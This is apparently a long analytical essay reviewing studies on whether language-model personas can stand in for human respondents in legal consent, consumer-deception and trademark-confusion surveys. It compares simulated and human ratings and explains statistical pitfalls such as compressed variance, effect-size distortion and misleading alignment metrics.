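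Arbel argues that the models must have learned this pattern from ordinary people, because legal doctrine would predict the opposite, that a lie undermines consent more when it matters more to the victim. But some areas of law distinguish a lie about what a thing is from a lie about the reasons for agreeing to it, and treat the first as more damaging to consent. Sommers cites commentators who call this distinction arbitrary or pointless, so a model could have learned the pattern from that legal literature or from Sommers's own article.

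The models reproduced the difference between the two lies, but their consent ratings were far too low. When the clerk lied about the points, people leaned towards saying that the customer had consented, averaging 4.72 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The models leaned heavily the other way, averaging 2.42. This matters because Sommers's main finding concerns the level of the ratings. Moral philosophers generally hold that fraud invalidates consent, but Sommers found that many people disagree. Across five studies, only between an eighth and a half of respondents denied that a person who agreed because of a lie had really consented. The models' ratings were closer to the philosophers' view than to the public's.

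Personas helped with the ratings of how much the lie about the points mattered, cutting the share of 7s, the top of the scale, from about 73% to about 42%. They didn't help with the consent ratings, which stayed low. Arbel suspects that safety training makes models less likely to describe a deceived person as consenting, but says the experiment can't establish this. If the suspicion is right, that's a problem for simulated deception surveys, because the same training would probably also make models respond more cautiously to misleading advertisements.

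### The hidden fee

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, based their story on a US Federal Trade Commission case against a car-loan company. William is buying a car when a salesperson tells him that a payment plan has no fees and shows him a flyer for "Frank's No Fee Financing". William signs without reading the terms, which allow a fee of $2.99 on every payment. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements about him on a seven-point scale. The researchers recruited 57 laypeople online and 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools.

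| Statement | Laypeople: mean | Laypeople: agree | Legally trained: mean | Legally trained: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 | 84% | 4.35 | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 62% | 3.51 | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 | 32% | 2.79 | 21% |

Arbel gives different sample sizes for the original study, 56 laypeople and 92 clerks in California courts, perhaps because the samples changed before the final version. Yet Arbel also describes the legal group as coming from Harvard and Yale. The size of the simulated sample is also unclear, since the text gives 127 and a footnote gives 423. These discrepancies don't affect the order of the three ratings, but they make it harder to know which lawyers the models resemble.

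All eight models ranked the statements in the same order as people did, with enforceability highest, consent in the middle and fairness lowest. Arbel treats this order as typical of lay thinking, but the legally trained group gave the same order. A careful reader might also work it out from the story, in which a man signs a contract after a salesperson lies to him. Matching the order is therefore only weak evidence that a model answers as a consumer would.

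To find out which group the models resembled, Arbel treated the three mean ratings as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each human group. With e, c and f for the enforceability, consent and fairness means, the distance between a model m and a human group h is

d = √[ (e_m − e_h)² + (c_m − c_h)² + (f_m − f_h)² ]

On the 2019 figures, the laypeople and the legally trained group are √(1.30² + 1.26² + 0.47²), or about 1.87 points, apart. Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. Chance could easily explain this split. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least five would be closer to the laypeople 36% of the time. The human means are also imprecise. With 57 people and a standard deviation of 2.08, the lay mean for consent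 has a margin of error of 1.96 × 2.08/√57, or about 0.54 points.

Averaged over the models, the enforceability ratings did not differ significantly from laypeople's, the consent ratings fell about halfway between the two groups, and the fairness ratings were significantly lower than laypeople's. Personas moved the models' average ratings about a third of a point closer to laypeople's on both consent and fairness. Six of the eight models moved closer overall, which is suggestive, but eight is again a small sample.

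Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 model means (eight models, three questions) were within one standard deviation of the lay mean, and calls this a coarse indication that models and people use the same scale. The test is very coarse because laypeople disagreed so much about William that the range within one standard deviation of their mean for consent, 2.69 to 6.85, covers most of the scale. The legally trained group's means would also fall within one standard deviation of the lay mean on all three questions, even though the group differed significantly from laypeople on two of them.

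A matching mean wouldn't guarantee a matching rate. If every persona gave William's consent a 5, the mean would be close to the lay mean of 4.77, but 100% of the personas would agree that he consented, compared with 62% of people. This is a realistic worry because models' answers tend to cluster narrowly. In the noodle experiment in *Beyond Averages*, models that matched people's mean purchases well could still match the distribution of purchases less well than a baseline that ignored the promotional offer. The human rate of 62% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, because it comes from only 57 respondents, so a close test of rates would need a much larger human sample.

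### The right direction and the wrong size

Arbel's case for comparing differences between conditions is reasonable, because nobody knows whether a model's 6 means the same as a person's 6. If a model rates everything one point too low, subtracting one condition's ratings from the other's removes the error. Subtraction also removes the effect of anything the model has memorized about how people usually answer, as long as that effect is equal in both conditions.

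Subtraction offers less protection when the difference itself has been published. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers state in the abstract of the final article that laypeople, unlike lawyers, believe such contracts are consented to and will be enforced as written. The consent article also appeared years before these models. The models clearly weren't reciting Sommers's averages, since their consent ratings were so far off. But a model could pass a test of direction by remembering only which way a result went, and Arbel concedes that the design can't rule out every leak.

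Arbel's argument would carry over to confusion surveys if the model made the same error in both groups, because a net rate is also a difference between two randomly assigned groups. If a label misleads 35% of people in the test group and 15% in the control group, the net rate is 20 points. A model that came out 10 points low in each group would produce rates of 25% and 5%, and the net rate would still be 20 points.

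In the consent experiment, the models' consent ratings were too low by 1.60 for the lie about the product and by 2.30 for the lie about the points, so the difference between the two lies was only a third as large as it was for people. One explanation is that ratings already averaging about 2 on a scale that starts at 1 can't fall much further, however bad the lie. Misperception rates also have a floor, at zero, so a model that sees through both the disputed and the cleaned-up version of an advertisement will produce two rates near zero and a net rate near zero, however many real shoppers are misled.

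On the other measure, how much the lie mattered, the models exaggerated the difference by about two thirds. The exaggerations were even larger in the negligence experiment. In Christopher Jaeger's original study, people judged someone who skipped a precaution 4.98 points more harshly on a 21-point scale when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. They judged the person 1.11 points more harshly when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking than when it wasn't, a difference that chance could explain. The models' judgments also depended more on what others did than on whether the precaution was worth its cost, but the effects were 9.71 and 4.41 points, about twice and four times the human ones, and both were statistically significant.

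Statistical significance can mislead here because simulated sessions cost so little. Running more of them narrows the margin of error around the model's average, but that average may differ from the human average. For the consent difference, Arbel's 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.50, which excludes both zero and the human estimate of 1.04. People barely responded to the cost of a precaution, yet a researcher with only the simulation would report a solid effect. Arbel points out that Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect a real effect of cost. A larger human study could settle the question.

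Suppose now that three models simulate the label that misleads 35% of the test group and 15% of the control group:

| | Test group | Control group | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Model A | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Model B | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Model C | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

All three models get the direction right and would count as aligned. But Model B's result would defeat a trademark owner's case and Model C's would make it look overwhelming, when the true figure is near the threshold many courts use.

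Knowing the direction of an effect may be enough to choose between two wordings of a disclosure, particularly if a test with people will follow. Arbel's example is a regulator who wants to know which of two formats makes a warning stand out more. A policymaker who wants to know whether a disclosure raises average consent from 3.2 to 3.8 needs precision that Arbel says current models can't reliably deliver. The same is true for anyone deciding whether an advertisement misleads enough people to justify action, or comparing its misperception rate with one from another survey. Arbel acknowledges that policymakers would probably rely on levels in practice, and designed the hidden-fee experiment for that reason.

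No single factor would correct the models' effect sizes in these experiments, because the models shrank one effect to a third of its human size, enlarged another by two thirds and quadrupled another. No one model was consistently the most accurate either. Mistral Medium came closest to the human differences on negligence, and Grok-4-Fast did on consent. When Arbel removed the personas from the consent experiment, GPT-5 Chat came closest.

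### Reading about a deception

Even perfect ratings in these experiments would not show whether a model can stand in for someone who falls for a lie. A respondent who reads about William learns that the salesperson promised there would be no fees, that the contract imposed them and that William never read it, and then judges his situation. A respondent in a deception survey would instead see the flyer and say what the plan costs, without anyone pointing out the catch.

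One of the three questions does ask about something respondents might get wrong. On that question, 84% of laypeople expected a court to make William pay, which Furth-Matzkin and Sommers regard as a mistake about the law. The models came closest to laypeople on this question, but the correct answer is unclear. Half of the legally trained respondents agreed with the laypeople, and Arbel doubts that every court would treat the practice as deceptive. The 84% is therefore not the kind of misperception rate a deception survey requires, and a model could give a high rating either because it shares a common misunderstanding or because it has a defensible view of what courts do.

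Another difference is that a synthetic respondent processes everything in its prompt, whereas William got into trouble because he, like almost everyone, didn't read the terms. This could distort the imaginary juice survey. Personas given the full packaging would read about the artificial flavours in the ingredient list, while many real shoppers would never turn the carton round. If the answers to the front label alone were accurate, the simulation would exaggerate how much the ingredient list corrects the false impression.

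Furth-Matzkin and Sommers ran a second experiment, which Arbel did not rerun, that would be a more demanding test for models. They gave 100 laypeople a similar story and asked what they would do in the customer's place. For some, the contract disclosed the fees in fine print, and for the others it didn't mention them. People answered in their own words, and three coders who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the answers. When the fine print disclosed the fees, 73% would simply have paid, compared with 15% when it didn't, a difference of 58 points. Respondents still learn about the lie, but the experiment otherwise has the structure of a deception survey, with two randomly assigned groups, free-text answers and a comparison of two rates.

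In a third experiment, with 151 people, the researchers varied whether the salesperson had lied. As long as the fine print disclosed the fees, the lie made little difference to whether people thought the contract would or should be enforced. To match these results, a model would have to give nearly the same answers with or without a blatant lie, which may be difficult for models that rated a deceived customer's consent at about 2 out of 7.

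## Believing false claims

A person misled by a label believes something false. The model behind a synthetic respondent has usually learned the truth, so it has to predict whether the person it is simulating would also know the truth and, if not, answer without using that knowledge.

### Knowing too much

Simulated people are often too accurate. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) call this "hyper-accuracy distortion" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They had OpenAI models answer ten general-knowledge questions as various named people. With one model, most of the simulated people answered all ten exactly right, even for obscure figures such as the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models didn't do this, so the researchers suspected that training models to be more truthful caused the distortion.

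Newer models still have the problem, as Pew's question about the First Amendment showed. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used a question from a European survey of people over 50 about how much €2,000 will grow to in two years at 10% interest. People gave a variety of answers, and some didn't know. Given only a demographic persona, Qwen 3 14B gave the correct answer, €2,420, nearly 100% of the time. 58% of its answers would have had to change to match the human distribution. Adding about 175 of each person's other survey answers to the persona reduced this to 37%. For a conventional program trained on people's answers to the same question, the figure was 23%.

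*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models that have not yet had chat training reproduce many common false beliefs and wrong methods, but usually less often than people do. It proposes adding a second model as a supervisor, which would estimate the probability that a person with a given background knows a fact and let the first model use the fact with that probability. This could work for school arithmetic, where teachers know how often pupils go wrong. For a new advertisement, however, the supervisor would need an estimate of how many people misread it, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

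Telling a model what its persona doesn't know does not fully stop it from using that knowledge. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* with five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. They collected 178 obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, and invented a twin with a similar-looking name for each, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models directly, with 96 questions each, the personas never claimed to know a real item. Yet on a seven-point scale, the personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented twins.

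For items with a bad record, the direction of the difference depended on the subject. Personas rated harmful household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins, as if they remembered the hazard. They rated brands with a bad record 0.63 points above their twins, perhaps because a real name seems more familiar than an invented one. In a confusion survey whose control group sees an invented brand, personas who supposedly know neither brand might still respond differently to the real one, which would affect the net rate. Lee and colleagues had no human comparison, though, and people may also prefer real names because they sound more natural.

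Information in the prompt is easier to control than knowledge from training. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes containing facts that a character could not know. When the character couldn't hear a remark, 11 open models still used its content 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so, but changing the layout and the character description raised the figure for two proprietary models to 13 and 21 points. Leaving the hidden facts out of the prompt solved the problem. In a simulated survey about Arbel's juice carton, the researcher would show the model only the front label if shoppers read only the front, but would first have to find out how many shoppers turn the carton round.

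### Thirteen false claims

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested directly whether models reproduce people's belief in false claims. They used three online surveys:

- In 2023, 486 Americans rated five health claims from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). One was that a copper bracelet can treat diabetes, and another that most generic sunscreens contain a cancer-causing chemical.
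- In 2025, 377 Americans said whether they agreed with three memes about climate change, such as one claiming that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.
- In 2020, 708 South Koreans rated five political claims about the pandemic on a four-point scale. One was that the government was restricting tests to keep case numbers down before an election.

Each survey also asked whether people would share the claim. The bracelet and sunscreen claims resemble advertising, but these are not deception surveys. People may have already believed the claims, and without a control group, the surveys cannot show how much reading them increased belief.

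Each synthetic respondent had a profile based on one participant. It gave demographics such as age, gender, education and income, along with political leaning and media habits. The health and Korean profiles also covered trust in science and the ability to understand medical information. The profile also described the people with whom the participant discussed such matters, for example their number, ages or politics, and which of them knew each other. The prompt told the model to answer only from the profile and never to reply "unknown". Separate prompts asked about belief and sharing, so the model couldn't copy one answer to the other. The models received text descriptions of the memes instead of the images.

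The researchers ran seven models, including GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3, in 13 configurations, some with explicit reasoning. The table compares people's answers to the average across all 13 configurations with the original prompt.

| Survey and question | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Earth mover's distance | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: belief | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
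| Health: sharing | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.279 |
| Climate: belief | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.293 |
| Climate: sharing | 0.032 | 0.085 | 0.154 |
| Korean politics: belief | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.316 |
| Korean politics: sharing | 0.194 | 0.079 | 0.020 |

The first two measures compare the overall distributions of answers, and both are 0 when the distributions are identical. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each answer occurs. Earth mover's distance also accounts for how far apart the answers are. It is the average distance that answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to turn one distribution into the other. The rank correlation measures how well the models order individual participants from the least to the most inclined to believe or share the claims, and would be 1 if the order were exactly right.

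The error in the simulated average also can't be larger than the earth mover's distance. In the climate survey, 40%, 59% and 50% of people agreed with the three memes, and a distance of 0.114 means the simulated average could be up to 11.4 percentage points too high or too low. The error may be smaller, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For single configurations, the distance on climate beliefs ranged from 0.056 to 0.435. No model or prompt was consistently the best, so a researcher without human data could not have known which one to trust.

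The models were worse at identifying who believed the claims. The correlations for belief were weak, between 0.24 and 0.32, and there was practically no relationship for sharing in South Korea.

### Beliefs that follow the profile too closely

Choi and colleagues also examined how answers about belief and sharing were related. People are more likely to share what they believe, but they sometimes share things they doubt, perhaps because they are funny or signal loyalty to a group. The models' answers barely distinguished the two, and both were much easier to predict from the profile than in people's answers. The researchers measured this predictability by fitting a regression that predicted each person's answers from their profile, then testing it on people left out of the fitting.

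| | Health | Climate | Korean politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief and sharing: people | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing: models | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile: people | 6.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% |
| Variation in belief explained by profile: models | 83.1% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
| Variation in sharing explained by profile: people | 19.1% | 20.5% | 4.2% |
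| Variation in sharing explained by profile: models | 86.2% | 75.2% | 58.0% |

For health beliefs, the traits in the profile explained about 7% of the variation among real people and 83% among simulated ones. The profile leaves out most of what determines whether someone believes in a copper bracelet, but the models answered as though it included nearly all of it.

The models' simulated answers depended mainly on attitudes and habits, such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Removing information about a participant's contacts made little or no difference to how well the regression predicted these answers, whereas both kinds of information helped predict real people's answers. The models' written reasoning mentioned the attitudes far more often than the contacts. In a searchable collection of training text, passages about misinformation often linked it to the same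 attitudes. Choi and colleagues call this suggestive because it doesn't prove that the training text caused the pattern.

The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the models. The simulated figures come from answers averaged over the 13 configurations, while each person answered only once, and averaging removes random variation. Suppose half of the variation in each configuration's answers came from the profile and the other half was independent noise. The profile would explain 50% of the variation in a single configuration, but after averaging it would explain

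0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/13) ≈ 93%.

Noise in real models is unlikely to be this independent, so the actual effect should be smaller. Averaging also can't be the whole explanation, because Bang and colleagues found overly correlated answers in individual models. They cite other research with the same result, including a simulation of philosophers whose views on different questions were too strongly correlated.

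Overly neat answers can distort a misperception rate in at least two ways. One is that the rate comes to depend too much on who is in the panel. Suppose an advertisement for a health product misleads 35% of people who distrust science and 20% of everyone else, while the model puts these figures at 75% and 3%. If 30% of the panel distrust science, the two rates are almost identical:

- People: 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 20% = 24.5%
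- Model: 0.30 × 75% + 0.70 × 3% = 24.6%

The simulation would look excellent if checked on this panel, but the product's buyers may distrust science more than the general public does. If half of the buyers distrust science, the true rate is 27.5% and the simulated rate is 39%. The company and its critics could each defend their own figure by disputing the choice of panel. Similar exaggerations of group differences appear in general attitude surveys.

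The other distortion occurs when a survey combines several answers. In the Notre Dame T-shirt experiment, Beebe and colleagues counted people as confused if they named the university in any of three answers. Suppose 10% of people name it in each answer. The confusion rate is then 10% if the same people name it every time, and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if the three answers are unrelated. The real rate would fall somewhere in between, but a model that links the answers too closely would push it towards 10%, even if it got the 10% for each answer right. Nobody seems to have tested this with an Eveready survey, and the size of the effect there is unknown because questions about belief and sharing differ from questions about who made or approved a shirt.

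### What 92% alignment means

*BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about simulating belief in misinformation, reporting "alignment up to 92%". Alignment here is the share of individual judgments that the model predicts correctly. For example, if a participant thought a headline was true, a prediction of "true" counts as a match.

The researchers used two collections of judgments by Americans. In MIST, 409 people each judged the same 100 headlines. In PANDORA, 318 people each judged three rumours about news events and natural disasters. The personas were very simple, such as a woman, a person of 60 or older, or someone who hadn't completed high school. The researchers added each group's beliefs to its persona, using answers from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes. For instance, if a group's most common answer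 about the importance of religion was 3 out of 10, the prompt included that answer. The questions covered seven kinds of belief, including trust in science and the media, moral values, and a tendency to suspect conspiracies.

| Prompt | MIST | PANDORA |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 88.9% | 56.8% |
| Demographics and group beliefs | 90.9% | 65.6% |

The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers tested the kinds of belief separately and reported whichever did best. Demographics alone made the predictions worse. The 92% came from Qwen2.5-14B after two rounds of further training, first on the group beliefs and then on people's judgments of headlines, rather than from prompting. (Another table in the same work lists 97.7% for this model on MIST using prompts alone, so 92% isn't the highest figure reported.) The researchers tested the trained model on new participants, but the headlines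 came from the same pool as those in its training, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict reactions to an advertisement outside its training data.

Even a genuine 92% could go with a badly wrong misperception rate. Suppose 100 people read a false headline and 10 believe it. A model that never believes it predicts 90 people correctly, so its alignment is 90%, but its misperception rate is zero. Now take a model that makes exactly 10 of the 100 personas believe it, chosen at random. Its misperception rate is perfect, but its expected alignment is only

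0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

Judged by alignment, the model that is useless for a deception survey comes out ahead.

Something like this probably explains the high scores on MIST. Without a persona, Qwen2.5-14B correctly classified 97% of the headlines as true or false and matched 96% of people's judgments, so most of the judgments it matched were correct. A deception survey has to count the people who believe false headlines. Borah and colleagues note that a model inclined to call such headlines false agrees with the sceptical majority but fails to match the people who believe them.

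So the results of *BELIEFSIM* and Choi and colleagues are compatible. A model can predict most individual answers because most people answer correctly, and still get the pattern of false beliefs wrong. PANDORA is a harder test because its rumours were less obvious. Accuracy was 58% on the rumours that people mostly agreed about, but 43%, worse than a coin toss, on those that divided them most. Accuracy on MIST held up better when people disagreed. A label that misleads a quarter of buyers also divides people, so the PANDORA scores are probably the better guide for such labels.

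Borah and colleagues tested whether the models' knowledge made it harder for them to match people's answers. For false headlines, they checked whether three models matched people more often when the models were more confident that the headline was false. The correlations were small without a persona, between 0.08 and 0.12, and close to zero when the prompt included some of the participant's own judgments of other headlines. The researchers concluded that knowledge was not the main obstacle. This is some evidence against the idea that models fail mainly because they can't disregard the truth, but it is limited because a match with a sceptic counts as much as a match with a believer, so the test cannot show whether the models produced enough believers.

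### A label that misled people but hardly moved models

The surveys above presented people with explicit false claims. Advertisements often work less directly, for example through who appears to be speaking. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested a cue of this kind on 505 Americans. Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick to tradition because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal.

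People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the source. The table shows the average ratings for the comments with fallacies.

| Stated source | People's average rating of fallacies |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No source given | 2.40 |

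Telling people that a human had written the comments made them rate bad arguments almost a point higher than when they were given no source, but didn't noticeably change their ratings of sound arguments. Participants who thought a human was mainly responsible for the comments also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same labels. Their ratings hardly changed with the label, and no difference between two labels was significant. Across all labels, their average ratings for the fallacies were 2.68, 2.35 and 2.19, respectively.

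Like a deception survey with a control group, the experiment keeps the text the same and changes only one element. If a survey tested a "recommended by doctors" badge this way and the models ignored it as they ignored these labels, the net rate would be close to zero however many people the badge misled. But the models in this experiment gave their own judgments of the comments and were not asked to answer as, say, a hurried 50-year-old reading the news. A persona might make them more responsive to such cues, or it might make them overreact, as the models did in Arbel's negligence experiment. The participants also rated the quality of an argument rather than reporting a belief about a product.

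### Equally bad at spotting fake reviews

Models are not always harder to fool than people. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 people in the United Kingdom 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the other half, with typing errors. Seven leading models of early 2025, including o1, judged the same reviews. The models' figures below are averages over all seven.

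| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews judged real | 65.8% | 83% |
| Fake reviews judged real | 64.2% | 91% |
| All judgments correct | 50.8% | 46% |

People and models were both about as accurate as random guessing, which would get 50% right, so neither group could tell real reviews from fake ones. But the share who took a fake review for a real one differed by 27 percentage points between the two groups. Comparing only overall accuracy would have missed most of that gap. In a survey of how many shoppers fake reviews deceive, this share is the misperception rate.

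People and models also misjudged different reviews. The higher a review's star rating, the more often people called it fake, which helped them catch enthusiastic fakes but also led them to reject genuine enthusiastic reviews. The models called nearly every review real, especially long ones, and Grok-3 never called any review fake. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which caught 31% of the fakes, close to the human figure of 36%, but recognised only 39% of the real reviews.

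These models also acted as detectors rather than as consumers with personas. The results still matter for confusion surveys, where the model may not know the right answer either. If a brand is new or obscure, the model has to guess who makes the product, as a shopper does, but it may guess from different clues. More capable models won't necessarily solve this. A newer model that caught nearly all the fake reviews would have a misperception rate close to zero, far below the human rate of 64%.

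## Reading logos, packages and advertisements

Many confusion and deception surveys depend on visual details, such as the colours of a label, the shape of a logo or a line of small print under a photograph. To stand in for a shopper, a model has to detect these details and also infer the meaning consumers see in them, which often nobody has put into words. For example, people associate faded colours with events far in the future, and a model can accurately report that a photograph is faded without making that connection.

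### Six marketing experiments

Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, tested the two abilities separately. They reran six published marketing experiments, most of which tested how a visual detail changes people's impression of a brand or product. They generated synthetic respondents with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026. Each model received its input either as plain text or as JSON, a structured data format, making four configurations with more than 800 synthetic respondents each.

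Each respondent had its own session and a persona with an age, gender and location. In most of the experiments, it saw one version of an image, rated the product or brand and explained the rating. It then answered a question that checked whether it had noticed the feature being tested, such as how circular the logo was. This question came last because it would have revealed the point of the experiment. Tsai and Lai counted a human effect as reproduced if the difference among synthetic respondents was statistically significant and in the same direction. The table shows the plain-text results.

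| What changed | Effect on people | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo describes the product more fully | Brand seems more authentic | Reproduced | Not significant |
| Event is far off instead of near | They pick less colourful pictures of it | Not significant | Not significant |
| Logo is circular instead of angular | Sofa seems more comfortable | Reversed | Reproduced |
| Logo is circular instead of angular | Sofa seems less durable | Not significant | Not significant |
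| Logo is asymmetrical | Brand seems more exciting | Not significant | Not significant |
| Laptop's colour is more vivid | Screen looks bigger | Not significant | Reproduced |
| Logo looks unstable | Safety products seem more useful | Not significant | Not significant |

All four configurations passed every check that they had seen the feature, but none reproduced more than two of the six human effects. (The sofa experiment counts as reproduced on the comfort result alone.) In some failures, the models showed a different effect from people rather than no effect. With an unstable-looking logo, GPT-5.4-mini rated ordinary products slightly more useful and safety products no more useful, while people do the opposite.

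The laptop experiment comes closest to a deception survey because people made a mistake about a fact. They estimated the screen at 15.28 inches when the colour was vivid and 14.41 inches when it was dull. GPT-5.4-mini estimated 14.95 and 14.60 inches, a difference 40% as large as people's. The other experiments measured impressions, such as excitement, which have no right answer.

Some of the human findings may be unreliable, since the original samples ranged from 69 to 220 people and some marketing effects fail to replicate. However, all six experiments were published before the models' training ended, so the training data could have included the results, yet the models failed to reproduce most of them.

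### The sofa with the angular logo

In the original sofa experiment, 69 undergraduates saw an advertisement with a circular or an angular logo and rated the sofa from 1 to 9. They found the sofa with the circular logo softer, which made it seem more comfortable and less durable. The table compares the students' average ratings with those of the plain-text configurations.

| Respondents | Comfort: circular | Comfort: angular | Durability: circular | Durability: angular |
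|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.44 | 5.85 | 3.43 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.51 | 6.83 | 7.60 | 7.34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.31 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 6.97 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the sofa with the angular logo as more comfortable, so a company relying on it would have picked the wrong logo. In its written explanations, it associated the angular logo with better support and therefore more comfort, which is reasonable but isn't the association people made. GPT-5.4-mini's explanations mentioned softness, as the theory of human responses predicts. Such explanations are only weak evidence of what produced a rating, whether they come from models or people.

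The reversal is probably real for GPT-4o-mini, though it is little evidence about other models. The JSON version of GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way, though not significantly, and Tsai and Lai say their results were stable when they repeated the experiments. The reversal could still conceivably be a fluke, because four configurations and seven outcomes make 28 tests. If the models had no real tendency either way, chance would produce about 28 × 0.025 = 0.7 significant reversals.

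GPT-5.4-mini got the direction right, and its effect size even looks like a near-perfect match. The measure is η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in the ratings that the logo's shape accounts for. It was 0.074 for the model and 0.071 for people. Yet the model's ratings differed by only 0.31 points between the two logos, about half the human difference of 0.59. For two equal groups whose averages differ by D, with a standard deviation of s within each group,

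η² = D² / (D² + 4s²)

The synthetic ratings also varied about half as much as people's, and halving both D and s leaves η² unchanged. In the authenticity experiment, a more extreme case, GPT-4o-mini's η² was 0.082, close to the human 0.091, but its ratings differed by 0.23 points, compared with 1.07 for people.

Both models' durability ratings were about three to four points too high. All 35 GPT-5.4-mini respondents who saw the circular logo answered 7.

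### Telling the model what people do

Tsai and Lai then tried to correct the models' responses by adding human evidence to the prompt, before the image. One version contained the original study's abstract, which states the theory and the direction of the effect. The other contained the study's results, including the average ratings and significance tests. The table shows how many of the seven outcomes each model reproduced. The counts were the same for plain text and JSON.

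| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Theory | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Statistics | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

GPT-5.4-mini, the newer model, responded much more strongly to the evidence, but often by the wrong amount. Given the theory, it rated the sofa's comfort at 6.57 with the circular logo and 4.69 with the angular one, a gap more than three times the human one. With the human statistics in the prompt, it answered 6.86 and 5.11, still about three times the human gap. Tsai and Lai describe the repaired effects as consistently weaker than the human ones, which is true of the authenticity experiment but not of this one. GPT-4o-mini stopped preferring the angular logo but showed no significant preference for the circular one.

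Adding the theory to the prompt also had side effects. In the experiment on near and distant events, respondents chose among three versions of a photograph, scored from 1 for the least colourful to 3 for the most. GPT-4o-mini originally averaged about 2.8 for both kinds of event. With the theory in its prompt, it averaged 1.64 for near events and 1.26 for distant ones. The difference was now in the right direction, but the model chose more faded pictures for both. In the laptop experiment, the theory weakened an effect that GPT-5.4-mini had previously reproduced, and the effect was no longer significant.

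Even a perfect repair would prove little, because the prompt contains the answer. Tsai and Lai acknowledge that success with the statistics shows the model can be steered, not that it agrees with people on its own. They also tried the repaired prompt on two new running-shoe logos. GPT-5.4-mini rated the two about equally authentic without evidence, but when given the statistics from the earlier authenticity experiment, it rated the more descriptive logo higher, at 6.44 against 6.03. No people were asked about these logos, so the test shows that the model can apply a rule to a new image, but not that the rule is true of that image.

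In a lawsuit, the parties usually dispute whether the rule applies. An expert whose prompt explains that shoppers confuse packages of the same colour will probably get personas that confuse them. Human data would be more useful for checking the simulated answers or correcting them statistically than as part of the prompt.

### Answers that hardly vary

Tsai and Lai also compared the spread of the ratings by dividing the synthetic standard deviation by the human one. A ratio of 1 would mean that synthetic respondents varied as much as people do. Without evidence in the prompt, the average ratios for the four configurations ranged from 0.34 to 0.50. Adding the statistics raised the ratio slightly for GPT-5.4-mini, to at most 0.49, and lowered it for GPT-4o-mini. One average came close to 1 when the prompt contained the theory, but only because of an outlier.

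Changing the temperature in the authenticity experiment did not widen the spread of ratings. The personas' ages and genders also made almost no difference to the ratings, except that older personas rated logos as less exciting.

As with the ratings of William's consent, a model can match the average human rating and still get the share of misled people wrong. Suppose people rate how strongly a picture suggests that a juice is freshly squeezed, and anyone who answers above 7 on a nine-point scale counts as misled. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 16% of people are misled. If the model's ratings had the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6, fewer than 1% of them would be above 7.

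### Choosing between designs

Evidence from commercial practice suggests the same conclusion. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. The tests covered 78 choices and 2,073 people. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same images and questions.

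| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite was people's favourite | 53% of choices | 65% of choices |
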